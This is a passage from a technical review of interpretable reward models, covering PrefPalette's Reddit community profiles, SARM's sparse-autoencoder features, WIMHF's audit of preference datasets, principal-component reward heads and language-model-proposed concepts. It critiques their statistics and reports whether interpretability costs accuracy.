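| | GPT-4o | Dialog-RPT | ValueScope | PrefPalette, scores only | PrefPalette |
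|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/unpopularopinion | 56.4 | 65.9 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| r/ProgrammerHumor | 55.6 | 68.0 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 75.7 |
| r/AskHistorians | 66.8 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 |
| r/AskOuija | 53.4 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| r/confession | 59.1 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| Average of 45 | 57.9 | 80.9 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 84.9 |

Dialog-RPT is an older model of Reddit feedback. The ValueScope column is for ValueScope's vote predictor, which reads the comment, the post's title and the time of posting. The scores-only version of PrefPalette combines plain attribute scores, much as ArmoRM does.

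Li and colleagues' headline result is that PrefPalette outperformed GPT-4o by 46.6 per cent. This is a relative gain, with PrefPalette scoring 84.9 per cent and GPT-4o 57.9, a difference of 27 percentage points. The comparison also favours PrefPalette, because they trained it on millions of Reddit votes but only prompted GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 57.8 per cent when asked to reason step by step, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 56.3.

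Any model with suitable training would probably have beaten GPT-4o here. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of model in *VASTU*, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half of them from the top 5 per cent by score in their community. They measured how often a model ranked a valued comment above an ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o scored only 0.62, even with the subreddit's description and the preceding comment. A logistic regression on text features scored 0.65 from the comment alone, and the best trained language model scored 0.74. Without special prompting, the large models rejected more than 80 per cent of the valued comments, often because they treated short jokes as low effort or penalised casual swearing.

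The 1.2-point lead over ValueScope is a better measure of PrefPalette's design. Li and colleagues say the gains are largest in communities with well-established norms, and cite the high accuracies for r/AskHistorians and r/confession. But the gains over ValueScope in those communities are 1.1 and 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 in r/ProgrammerHumor.

High accuracy can also have little to do with the attributes. Every trained model scores around 90 per cent on r/AskOuija, where members spell out answers to questions, mostly one letter per comment. Attributes such as empathy and tradition are of little use in predicting whether a lone "E" will get more votes than a lone "T". Timing or a comment's position in the conversation seems a more likely explanation for the accuracy.

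### What the attributes add

Li and colleagues also trained versions with only some of the attributes, or none.

| | No attributes | 9 style norms | 10 Schwartz values | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/humor | 87.3 | 91.8 | 88.6 | 91.4 |
| r/destiny2 | 71.2 | 73.3 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| r/Conservative | 74.5 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| r/TooAfraidToAsk | 70.8 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Average of 45 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 84.4 | 84.9 |

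A model without attributes reaches 83.7 per cent, the same as ValueScope. Adding all 19 attributes raises this by 1.2 points, and either group alone provides more than half of that gain, so the two groups overlap considerably. The gain is much larger in r/humor, where the style norms add 4.5 points. This is the most convincing single result for the attributes, because the norms include humour and sarcasm.

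Most of the average gain comes from hidden states, which a reader can't inspect. With plain attribute scores, accuracy is 84.0, only 0.3 points above the model without attributes. Replacing those scores with hidden states adds the other 0.9 points. Li and colleagues credit the flexible weighting of attributes in this richer form. But the hidden states also give the preference model 19 extra representations of the comment, each from a separately trained network, and these could help regardless of which labels the networks were trained on. A comparison with detectors trained on arbitrary distinctions would distinguish between the two explanations.

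Community votes may be hard to capture with any list of named attributes. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models restricted to explicit criteria with models that learn directly from the text, on 42 tasks from coding to comedy. Among shared preferences, explicit criteria captured community votes least well and selections by expert editors or judges best. The criteria also tended to fall further short as the number of people judging grew.

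### One month later

Li and colleagues took the models trained on 2022 data and tested them on comments from January 2023. PrefPalette fell from 84.9 to 69.3 per cent, ValueScope from 83.7 to 68.0, and the scores-only version from 84.0 to 68.0. Dialog-RPT fell furthest, to 56.2.

A community's taste is unlikely to change that much in a month. Some of the accuracy on the 2022 data must come from temporary factors, perhaps that year's topics or how votes built up over time. The results give little support for Li and colleagues' conclusion that the attributes make preference models more robust to such shifts. PrefPalette lost 15.6 points, and ValueScope, which has no attribute detectors in its vote predictor, lost 15.7. The results fit better with their suggestion elsewhere that information about posting time, which the more robust models used in training, helps models stay accurate.

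### The community profiles

To get a profile, Li and colleagues average each attention weight over a subreddit's comments. These are the highest and lowest attributes for six communities:

| Community | Largest weights | Smallest weights |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | verbosity, stimulation | security, power |
| r/MaliciousCompliance | sarcasm, directness | assertiveness, power |
| r/RoastMe | directness, sarcasm | achievement, security |
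| r/femalefashionadvice | hedonism, tradition | sarcasm, power |
| r/2meirl4meirl | tradition, humour | formality, assertiveness |
| r/dataisbeautiful | stimulation, empathy | security, achievement |

Several of these are intuitive. Members of r/AskHistorians expect long, well-researched answers, and r/MaliciousCompliance collects stories about people who spitefully obey a silly order to the letter. Supportiveness has its largest weight in r/raisedbynarcissists, a support forum. Tradition and empathy are more surprising as the top attributes for, respectively, r/2meirl4meirl, whose members trade bleak jokes about their own lives, and a forum about charts.

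Some of the pattern seems to be common to all communities. In five of the six rows, power or security has one of the two smallest weights. Stimulation (novelty and excitement, in Schwartz's theory) ranks first in every example that Li and colleagues publish from r/humor, r/confession and r/blackmirror. They take this to mean that engaging content gets votes in every community. It could also mean that the stimulation detector's hidden state is useful to the model for some other reason, or contains larger numbers. Either way, an attribute's rank within one community is less informative than a comparison of its weight across communities.

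### Testing the profiles against votes

Li and colleagues checked the r/AskHistorians profile by correlating attributes with votes. They measured verbosity by counting characters. Four annotators compared the comments in 100 pairs for each of three other attributes, stimulation, security and power.

| Attribute | Community | Weight | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | r/AskHistorians | high | 0.12 |
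| Stimulation | r/AskHistorians | high | 0.10 |
| Security | r/AskHistorians | low | −0.04 |
| Power | r/AskHistorians | low | −0.06 |
| Verbosity | r/HighQualityGifs | low | −0.06 |

The order matches the profile, but a correlation of 0.12 means that length accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in votes. Li and colleagues point out that small effects are to be expected when votes depend on so many things. The larger problem is that 100 pairs are too few for a precise estimate. With a sample that size, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.1 in either direction, so the three results from human annotators are all compatible with no relationship.

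The negative correlations are also weaker support than they appear. Li and colleagues count near-zero or negative values as confirmation that an attribute has low importance. But if a community strongly disliked long comments, verbosity would matter a great deal and would have a large negative correlation with votes. Because the weights have no sign, they should be compared with the absolute size of the correlation, which here is 0.12 against 0.06.

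ValueScope can recover the direction. Park and colleagues rewrite a comment to change one norm, predict the votes for both versions and plot the change in predicted votes against the change in the norm. In their illustration, turning "ty!" into "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5. Repeating this over many comments gives a curve for each community and norm, with its highest point at the level the community likes best. A curve can show that a community welcomes sarcasm only up to a point, which a single weight can't show even with a plus or minus sign. However, nobody posted the rewritten comments, so their votes are only a model's predictions.

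Some attributes count in a comment's favour in one community and against it in another. Goyal and colleagues analysed one of their simpler models with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs and marks each share as positive or negative. Polite, agreeable and supportive language was the strongest indicator of a valued comment in advice communities (+0.121), but counted slightly against comments about gaming (−0.056) and science (−0.048). Talking about oneself raised the prediction in advice communities (+0.098) and lowered it in science (−0.070). Goyal and colleagues caution that these are correlations, but the ranking of the features was fairly stable when they refitted the model on different parts of the data. Separate models for each community did only slightly better than one model for all of them (0.74 against 0.73 for the best type of model), so the differences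 between communities account for little of what a good model can predict.

### Explanations of single comments

Li and colleagues also publish pairs of comments on which PrefPalette and ValueScope disagree, each with the three most influential attributes and their scores. The two r/humor examples have identical scores (stimulation 7.80, empathy 7.67 and humour 7.48), although one is about a comedian's former students and the other about a Pokémon joke, and PrefPalette got only the first right. The examples from r/confession also share one set of scores, as do those from r/blackmirror. The scores must therefore describe the community as a whole, so they can't be used to explain why the model succeeded on one pair and failed on another.

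The accompanying commentary doesn't fit the numbers either. It credits the success in r/humor to humour and sarcasm, though sarcasm isn't among the three listed attributes. For r/confession it names empathy and supportiveness, but the list has stimulation, directness and hedonism. It also praises the model for choosing an understanding reply about stolen dentures over a judgemental one, but in the published example the denture joke is the comment that lost. A plausible profile of a community makes it easy to claim that the model followed it.

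### Weights without detectors

Running 19 extra networks for every comment is expensive, so Li and colleagues train PrefPalette to work without them. At training step t out of T, the model ignores the attributes with probability

$$p(t)=\min\left(0.8,\ \frac{t}{0.75\,T}\right)$$

The probability of leaving out the attributes rises steadily and reaches 0.8 after 60 per cent of training. The model uses the attributes about 44 per cent of the time over the whole run, but only 20 per cent of the time after that point. When the finished model runs without detectors, its score loses the second term and becomes **w**_p^⊤**h** + b_p. This is the same form as an ordinary reward model, which gives one unexplained number.

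Training alongside the detectors may still have helped the model by teaching it to represent sarcasm or supportiveness in **h** itself. But when the model calculates a score without the detectors, the attention weights play no part in it. If someone switches the detectors back on to read the weights, they describe a different calculation from the one that produced the score. At best, the profiles show which detectors helped predict a community's votes during training. That may tell us something about the community, but it doesn't explain any particular decision.

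### A community's votes and a member's preferences

Li and colleagues present PrefPalette as a step towards personalisation, but its data do not show any individual's preferences. A comment's score combines the votes of everyone who saw it and chose to vote. Goyal and colleagues, who also use Reddit scores to measure approval, note that these scores are distorted because visible comments collect more votes, early comments have longer to collect them, and earlier votes influence later ones.

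*Density-Guided Response Optimization* makes the underlying assumption explicit.

This 2026 paper assumes that responses a community accepts repeatedly are more likely to match its preferences, though each individual signal is noisy. That is reasonable for the community as a whole, but any one member may not share those preferences. *CommunityBench* (2026) more cautiously represents a community's preference as a distribution over possible responses, which leaves room for disagreement. Spangher and colleagues put personal preference in the same term of their equation as noise, separate from the shared preference they set out to explain. That term contains much of what matters for building a personal assistant.

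A subreddit's profile also describes preferences in only one setting. The same person may enjoy insults in r/RoastMe and want sympathy in r/raisedbynarcissists. Both profiles could describe the votes accurately without showing how that person wants an assistant to answer a question about tax. Applying a community's weights to its members could also push them towards the majority's taste, and Li and colleagues warn of echo chambers and manipulation.

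## Attributes discovered in preference data

The compositional model, ArmoRM and PrefPalette can explain preferences only in terms of a predefined list of attributes. If annotators respond to something else, the explanation names a listed attribute instead, as it named length instead of warmth in the earlier example. Some researchers therefore look for attributes in the data. They use sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many, or principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Both methods produce unnamed quantities that researchers must interpret. Other researchers ask a language model to read preference pairs and propose reasons for the choices. These attributes have names from the start, but researchers still need a way to measure them.

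### Inside a sparse autoencoder

A language model represents a text internally as a list of several thousand numbers. A single number rarely means anything, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and each number takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. Its encoder turns the list **x** into a list of feature values **z**, and its decoder tries to rebuild **x** from them:

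$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}$$

Training adjusts the two matrices and **b** to make the squared distance between **x** and its reconstruction as small as possible. TopK, the sparsity constraint, keeps the K largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. Without it, a long enough **z** could copy **x**, and the features would be no more readable than the original numbers. Because each text must be reconstructed from only K features, the network does best with features for things that recur across texts, such as computer code or an apology. But the training objective measures only reconstruction, so a feature need not match a concept that people have a word for.

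### SARM: a weight for every feature

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the encoder from a sparse autoencoder into a reward model called SARM. They first trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of web text, using the internal activity halfway through a Llama-3 model. They used only the activity at the last token of each sentence, hoping to capture the meaning of the whole sentence. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the encoder turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once.

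They then discarded the decoder and the upper half of the language model, and trained one weight per feature with the Bradley-Terry loss on about 80,000 preference pairs:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,z_i$$

This is again a weighted sum of attributes, but it doesn't require the ratings that ArmoRM needed for its detectors. The weights are the same for every prompt, but a full explanation is still long because a comparison between two answers can involve up to 384 active features.

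To name the features, Zhang and colleagues ran SARM on the preference pairs of RM-Bench and collected texts that activated each one. GPT-4o read these texts, described what they had in common and rated how consistent the pattern was, from 1 to 5. These are six of the ten features they publish:

| Feature | Label | Weight × 10⁴ | One text that activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 | The end of a chemistry calculation |
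| 5500 | General advice | +7.63 | Help with choosing between two science books |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 | A warning about requesting sensitive data by email |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | A joke about nationalities in a bar |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | Instructions to delete evidence of hacking |
| 34669 | Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 | A reminder that stealing is risky |

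The signs of the weights make sense, but some of the labels fit poorly. The feature labelled "ethical considerations" also responds to a routine offer to answer further questions, and the one labelled "derogatory and offensive" also responds to advice about living frugally and changing address. The same sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". One concept can also have several features. Four of the ten concern crime or violence, so making SARM penalise criminal advice less would mean finding and changing all of them.

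The features may also mix concepts more than they did in the original autoencoder, because Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder but kept training the layers that feed into it. The encoder had learned to separate concepts in the original model's activations, and these change as the lower layers learn to predict preferences. GPT-4o labelled the features after this training, so the labels describe the finished model.

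### Editing one of SARM's weights

Multiplying the weight of feature i by a constant c changes an answer's score by (c − 1)w_i z_i. If the feature is inactive, z_i is zero and the score stays the same. This is an advantage over an ordinary reward model, in which changing one parameter can affect every answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a single feature. They chose the one most closely associated with the safer answer in RM-Bench's safety pairs, multiplied its weight by a constant, and plotted scores on RewardBench 2 before and after. The scores of good answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while those of all other answers barely changed.

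Once the feature is active, the size of the rise is simple arithmetic. The test adds evidence that the feature is active mainly on safe answers. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because "all other answers" combines bad answers to safety prompts with every answer about mathematics, facts and other topics. If the bad safety answers had risen too, the combined plot might hardly show it. A better measure would be how often the safe answer scores higher than the unsafe answer to the same prompt, but Zhang and colleagues give only the two distributions.

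### WIMHF: the features of a dataset

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to audit preference data before training a reward model on it. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, WIMHF. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers. WIMHF subtracts answer B's numbers from answer A's and uses the differences to train a small autoencoder with 32 features, an average of four of which are active per pair. A feature's value is positive when A shows more of it and negative when B does.

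The annotators' choices play no part in this step, so the features describe how the answers in a dataset differ, whether or not anyone cares about the difference. Movva and colleagues call these measurable preferences. If both answers in every pair were equally formal, no number of labels would reveal whether people like formality. To find the expressed preferences, meaning the differences that predict choices, they fit a logistic regression for each feature:

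$$P(A \text{ preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β_j is the effect of feature j between answers of equal length.

They applied this to seven datasets: LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers; PRISM and Community Alignment, which record conversations about people's values; HH-RLHF; a set of Reddit replies; PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset; and the mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. For five of the datasets, they compared the 32 features with a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The scores below are AUC, a measure of ranking on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

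| Dataset | Reward model | 32 features | Share of the gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 67% |

On average, 32 features recover two thirds of what the reward model can predict. The share is lowest on HH-RLHF, where most of the loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied. A regression on the full embeddings achieves only about half of the reward model's gain there, and reducing the embeddings to 32 features loses another fifth.

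### Preferences nobody asked for

The most useful result is a list of attributes that annotators reward but developers probably don't want. "Change in win rate" is how much more or less often an answer wins when it shows the attribute, with length held equal.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14% |
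| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |

Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. In these pairs, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. HH-RLHF annotators had the opposite preference. Developers often mix such datasets, so they train one reward model on conflicting preferences about refusals.

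The sustainability result shows that an accurate label can still be misleading. The examples suggest that annotators disliked answers that brought up sustainability when the prompt had nothing to do with it. The result probably doesn't mean that they don't care about the environment, especially as three quarters of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could miss this distinction and mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

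Movva and colleagues also tested whether the refusal feature identifies the pairs that make reward models less safe. They swapped the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, so that the refusal became the preferred answer, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, while its accuracy on everything else stayed within the margin of error. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on the safety part. The new model is still far from safe, since ArmoRM scores 82.2 per cent, but such a large gain from changing so few labels would be unlikely if the feature picked out the wrong pairs. The same swap also moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points in LMArena's ranking system.

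The autoencoder showed that refusals were worth looking for. Once a developer knows that refusals are the problem, a language model can find them without an autoencoder. Movva and colleagues did this in a side check, which found explicit refusals in 8.8 per cent of pairs.

### Principal components as rewards

Principal component analysis is simpler and needs no training. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, use it to split one reward model into many, which they call Decomposed Reward Models. The last layer of a reward model computes a score **w**·φ(x,y), where φ is the backbone's representation of the prompt and answer. A preference is therefore a direction **w** in the space of representations. For about 550,000 preference pairs, Luo and colleagues calculate

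$$\mathbf{z}=\varphi(\text{chosen})-\varphi(\text{rejected})$$

The first principal component is the direction in which these differences vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Each component serves as the **w** of its own reward model, or "head". The sign of a component is arbitrary, so Luo and colleagues keep 50 components and their opposites, giving 100 heads.

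The method starts from chosen and rejected answers, but the choices have little influence on the components. The analysis depends on the average of **zz**ᵀ, the table of products between the entries of **z**. Swapping the labels on a pair turns **z** into −**z**, which leaves every product unchanged. The choices matter only through the average of **z**, which the analysis subtracts at the start. That average is the most direct evidence of what people have in common, so the components, like WIMHF's features, mostly describe how answers differ.

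Luo and colleagues do offer a derivation that connects the components to preferences. They approximate the Bradley-Terry objective, with a penalty of strength λ on the size of **w**, and find that the best direction satisfies

$$\Sigma\mathbf{w}=\frac{2\lambda}{c}\,\mathbf{w}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. This has the form of the equation that defines principal components, but Luo and colleagues leave the constant c unspecified. Working out the approximation gives c = −1/4. The variance along a component can't be negative, so the only solution is **w** = 0. They describe the connection as approximate, but the derivation doesn't support even that. The method's success more likely comes from its backbones, which in the main experiments are existing reward models and so already represent what people tend to like.

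### Naming the components

Luo and colleagues named the heads by testing all 100 on pairs grouped by attribute and noting which head was most accurate for each. These are the results on one benchmark with a 2-billion-parameter backbone, next to an ordinary reward model trained on the same data:

| Attribute | Best head | Accuracy | Ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 9 and 26 (tied) | 0.798 | 0.506 |
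| Humour and entertainment | 9 | 0.964 | 0.690 |
| Narrative and storytelling | 12 | 0.825 | 0.662 |
| Linguistic creativity | 12 | 0.885 | 0.817 |
| Scientific rigour | 34 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

Picking the best of 100 heads inflates these scores. With only a little over 80 pairs per attribute, the best of 100 heads making independent random predictions would score about 0.64. Most of the scores are well above that, so the heads do capture something related to the attributes.

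The heads' names describe where each head does well on a benchmark, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine each head to identify its attribute. Head 9, for example, is best at both humour and user-friendliness, and might simply favour an informal tone. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the best head for humour is also the best for linguistic creativity, rather than user-friendliness, and head 0 is best at scientific rigour and the most accurate overall. Components also have to be at right angles to one another, even though the attributes people name tend to overlap.

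Heads can be useful even if they have no meaningful names. Luo and colleagues adapted the heads to each attribute by giving more weight to those that did well on five example pairs. With the smaller backbone, this raised average accuracy from 0.714 for the ordinary reward model to 0.900. Using 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, gave 0.848, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came from having many directions and a few examples for weighting them. With the larger backbone, the better of two sets of random directions provided just over a third of the improvement.

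### Concepts proposed by a language model

In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) began by giving Gemini-1.5-Pro batches of preference pairs and asking it to name concepts that might explain the choices. After merging duplicates, they had the model define each concept and judge, for every pair, which answer fitted the definition better. Each judgement is recorded as +1, −1 or 0, and these scores go into a logistic regression.

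Their data cover eight domains with 800 pairs each: five groups of Reddit forums (general, travel, food, legal, and book and film recommendations), software questions from Stack Overflow, the safety dataset PKU, and the general dataset UltraFeedback. They used half of the pairs to find concepts and the other half to train and test the regression. A concept's weight in domain d has two parts:

$$\beta^{(d)}=b+s^{(d)}$$

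The shared part b applies in every domain, and s^(d) is the adjustment for one domain. The training objective requires b to predict choices by itself, so that it still works in a new domain. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes many of them to exactly zero. Calderon and colleagues report a weight as a "lift", the percentage by which the concept raises the predicted probability of winning. The lift is about 50 times the weight, so a weight of 0.1 gives a lift of about 5%, which raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.525.

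They fitted the regression separately to the choices of humans, two reward models and nine AI judges, which are language models prompted to choose the better answer. It predicted 65.5 per cent of the human choices, about as many as the best AI judge they tried. It also predicted between 78 and 85 per cent of the AI judges' choices but only about 70 per cent of the reward models', so the named concepts explain reward models much less completely than judges.

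### What people and models reward

People put strong emphasis on clarity, authority and confidence. They shared some priorities with the models, such as expertise and depth of knowledge. But accuracy and factuality, which were among GPT-4o's top concepts, had no weight for people. Helpfulness also ranked highly for language models. Calderon and colleagues suggest that non-experts favour answers that sound knowledgeable because they can't easily check the content.

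That is plausible, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to truth. The penalty tends to keep one of two overlapping concepts and drop the other, so the weight on "expertise" may include some of the effect of accuracy. Gemini also labelled which answer was more accurate, and another language model's labels are likely to agree with Gemini's, even where they are wrong. The preferences come mostly from users of Reddit and Stack Overflow. Calderon and colleagues limited the effects of timing and length by requiring the winner to be the later post and similar in length to the loser, but these are still community votes. In UltraFeedback, the "human" labels come from GPT-4.

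Two experiments suggest that the differences are at least partly real. In one, Calderon and colleagues told a language model to write answers with a judge's four most important concepts in mind. With GPT-4o-mini as the writer and Gemini-1.5-Pro as the judge, these answers beat answers written without such instructions 85.9 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Answers written with four random concepts in mind won 65.1 per cent of the time. When the judge was QRM, one of the reward models, the figures were 55.1 and 44.1 per cent.

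In the other experiment, Calderon and colleagues used pairs of answers on which an AI judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places. They asked a model to decide these pairs using the four concepts that mattered most to people relative to the judge. In all ten combinations they tried, the model matched people's choices more closely with these concepts than with random ones, by 1.6 to 5.6 percentage points.

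### What each method can discover

The concepts a language model proposes reflect its prior assumptions about why somemight prefer an answer. This works well when the reasons for a preference are sensible, and Calderon and colleagues' list includes specific ones such as avoiding self-promotion and suggesting changes to a recipe. It may work less well when the reasons seem perverse. Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model proposes principles from preference pairs. They took each method's top ten features on each of five datasets. When each method's features were tested in a separate regression, 43 of WIMHF's 50 were statistically significant predictors, compared with 28 of the other method's. None of the proposed principles captured LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers or heavy formatting. The proposed principles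 did better on PKU, where eight of the ten were significant in a joint regression, compared with four of WIMHF's.

None of these methods can find an attribute that doesn't vary between the answers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave their annotators the same instructions, but WIMHF found different kinds of features in the two datasets. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed in tone, style and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to express diverse values, and differed more in content.

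### Do the same features come back?

Movva and colleagues ran WIMHF twice on HH-RLHF from different random starting points, and again with a different embedding model. They matched each feature to the one with the most similar description in the other run. Most of the matches they publish are close, but one looser match pairs a feature about withholding instructions for harmful acts with one about brief answers that lack detail. This method matches every feature, even if the other run has nothing similar, and they don't report how many matches are good.

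Researchers also choose the number of features. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 features yielded 24 distinct ones, while one with 128 yielded 72. The larger one didn't predict better, so accuracy can't be used to decide which list is right. SARM's benchmark score likewise changed by less than two points when Zhang and colleagues varied the number of features fourfold, but this doesn't mean the same concepts reappear.

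### How far to trust a label

SARM's labels have had the weakest test, because GPT-4o rated the consistency of the same texts it had just used to write the description. A description can fit a handful of strong examples but none of the other texts that activate the feature.

WIMHF checks each label on new data. GPT-5 describes a feature from five pairs, and GPT-5-mini then picks the answer that better fits the description in each of 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues correlate these picks with the feature's values and drop any label whose correlation isn't statistically significant. On average, about 20 of the 32 labels pass. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components of the same embeddings, only about five passed, which is further reason to doubt the names of Luo and colleagues' heads.

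With 300 pairs, a label needs a correlation of only about 0.18 to pass. The average over all features is 0.33, which corresponds to about 11 per cent of the variation in a feature's values. Even a perfect label wouldn't reach 1, because the checking model identifies only which answer has more of the feature, not how much more. Still, a typical label leaves out much of what its feature responds to, and Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples across a range of values before drawing conclusions.

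They also compared the features with reasons that Community Alignment's annotators had written for their choices. Using a language model to judge matches, they found that at least one of a pair's four active features matched the written reason in 60.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for four random inactive features. The labels therefore carry information, but they are broad enough that four random ones fit a third of explanations by chance. Three outside researchers judged all 47 of the features they saw to be interpretable. These researchers rated only whether the descriptions were clear, so a feature could pass with an inaccurate description.

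Calderon and colleagues avoid this problem because their concepts are definitions rather than guesses about a hidden feature. The remaining uncertainty is whether Gemini applies each definition as a person would. Six people annotated 400 concepts each, and 85 per cent of the time Gemini's judgements were at least as close to the majority view as an individual annotator's.

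## What interpretability costs in accuracy

Attribute-based designs restrict a reward model so that people can read it, and many researchers expect any such restriction to reduce accuracy. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025) quotes his claim that "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors" in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* and argues that it is generally false.

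### The argument from restriction

The argument that requiring interpretability lowers accuracy starts from the fact that interpretable models are a subset of all the models a training procedure could pick. The best model in the full set must therefore be at least as good as the best interpretable one. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, show that this reasoning is correct for fit to the training data, where a search over the full set always matches or beats a search over the subset.

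Accuracy on unseen examples is another matter, because a training procedure sees only a sample and may not find the best model in its set. Dziugaite and colleagues split the error on unseen data in two:

$$R(\hat h)=\underbrace{R^{*}(\mathcal H)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-R^{*}(\mathcal H)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Here R is the error rate, ĥ is the model that training selects from the set H, and R*(H) is the lowest error rate of any model in H. Restricting H can raise the approximation error but cannot lower it. However, it often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller set has fewer models that fit chance patterns in the training data.

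Restricting a reward model to a readable form can improve its accuracy on a small dataset and reduce it on a large one. Suppose the best unrestricted model gets 25 per cent of unseen pairs wrong and the best readable model 28 per cent. With a few hundred training pairs, training might produce an unrestricted model with an error 9 points above the best of its kind, and a readable model 3 points above. The readable model would then be more accurate, with an error of 31 per cent against 34. With a million pairs, those gaps might shrink to 1 point and half a point, and the unrestricted model would be more accurate, with an error of 26 per cent against 28.5.

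Noisy labels also make a readable model more likely to match the accuracy of a complex one. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier datasets tend to leave a larger share of models performing about equally well. Rudin had argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a large set of about equally good models probably includes a readable one. She saw this when predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, where complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data.

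Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems, mostly with tabular data. She counts vision and language as problems with little noise, where large neural networks dominate. Preference prediction falls between the two, since its input is text but its labels are noisy. Attribute-based designs usually use a language model to process the text and restrict only the step from its representation to the score. The argument from noise might hold for that step, but it doesn't guarantee anything.

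Sometimes a good readable model exists but is too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from logic in which a rule with three alternatives fits the data perfectly, but no known method finds it in reasonable time. A longer, less readable version of the same rule is easy to learn.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), requiring a model to be interpretable reduces accuracy when none of the accurate models are interpretable. Measuring this loss means comparing two reward models with the same backbone and training data, only one of which is constrained to be interpretable.

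Few comparisons so far meet these conditions. ArmoRM beat its own backbone on RewardBench, but it used extra ratings and about a million more preference pairs. PrefPalette added 19 networks along with its attributes. The compositional model used the same language model and training pairs as the standard reward model it beat, but the dataset was small, and a restriction should help most on small datasets.

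To test whether interpretability had made SARM worse, Zhang and colleagues compared it with mainstream reward models on RewardBench 2 and concluded that it performed better. But SARM also discards the upper half of its language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* that a backbone that has already learned from the preference data used in the test can hide the effect of adding concepts. They therefore used Llama-2 7B, which came out before their dataset, UltraFeedback. Their reward model predicts ten named concepts, such as correctness and readability, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. They compared several ways of choosing which concept labels to acquire and found similar preference accuracy with all of them. The comparison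 didn't include an unconstrained model, so it doesn't show how much using concepts lowers accuracy.

### A mixture of experts with three penalties

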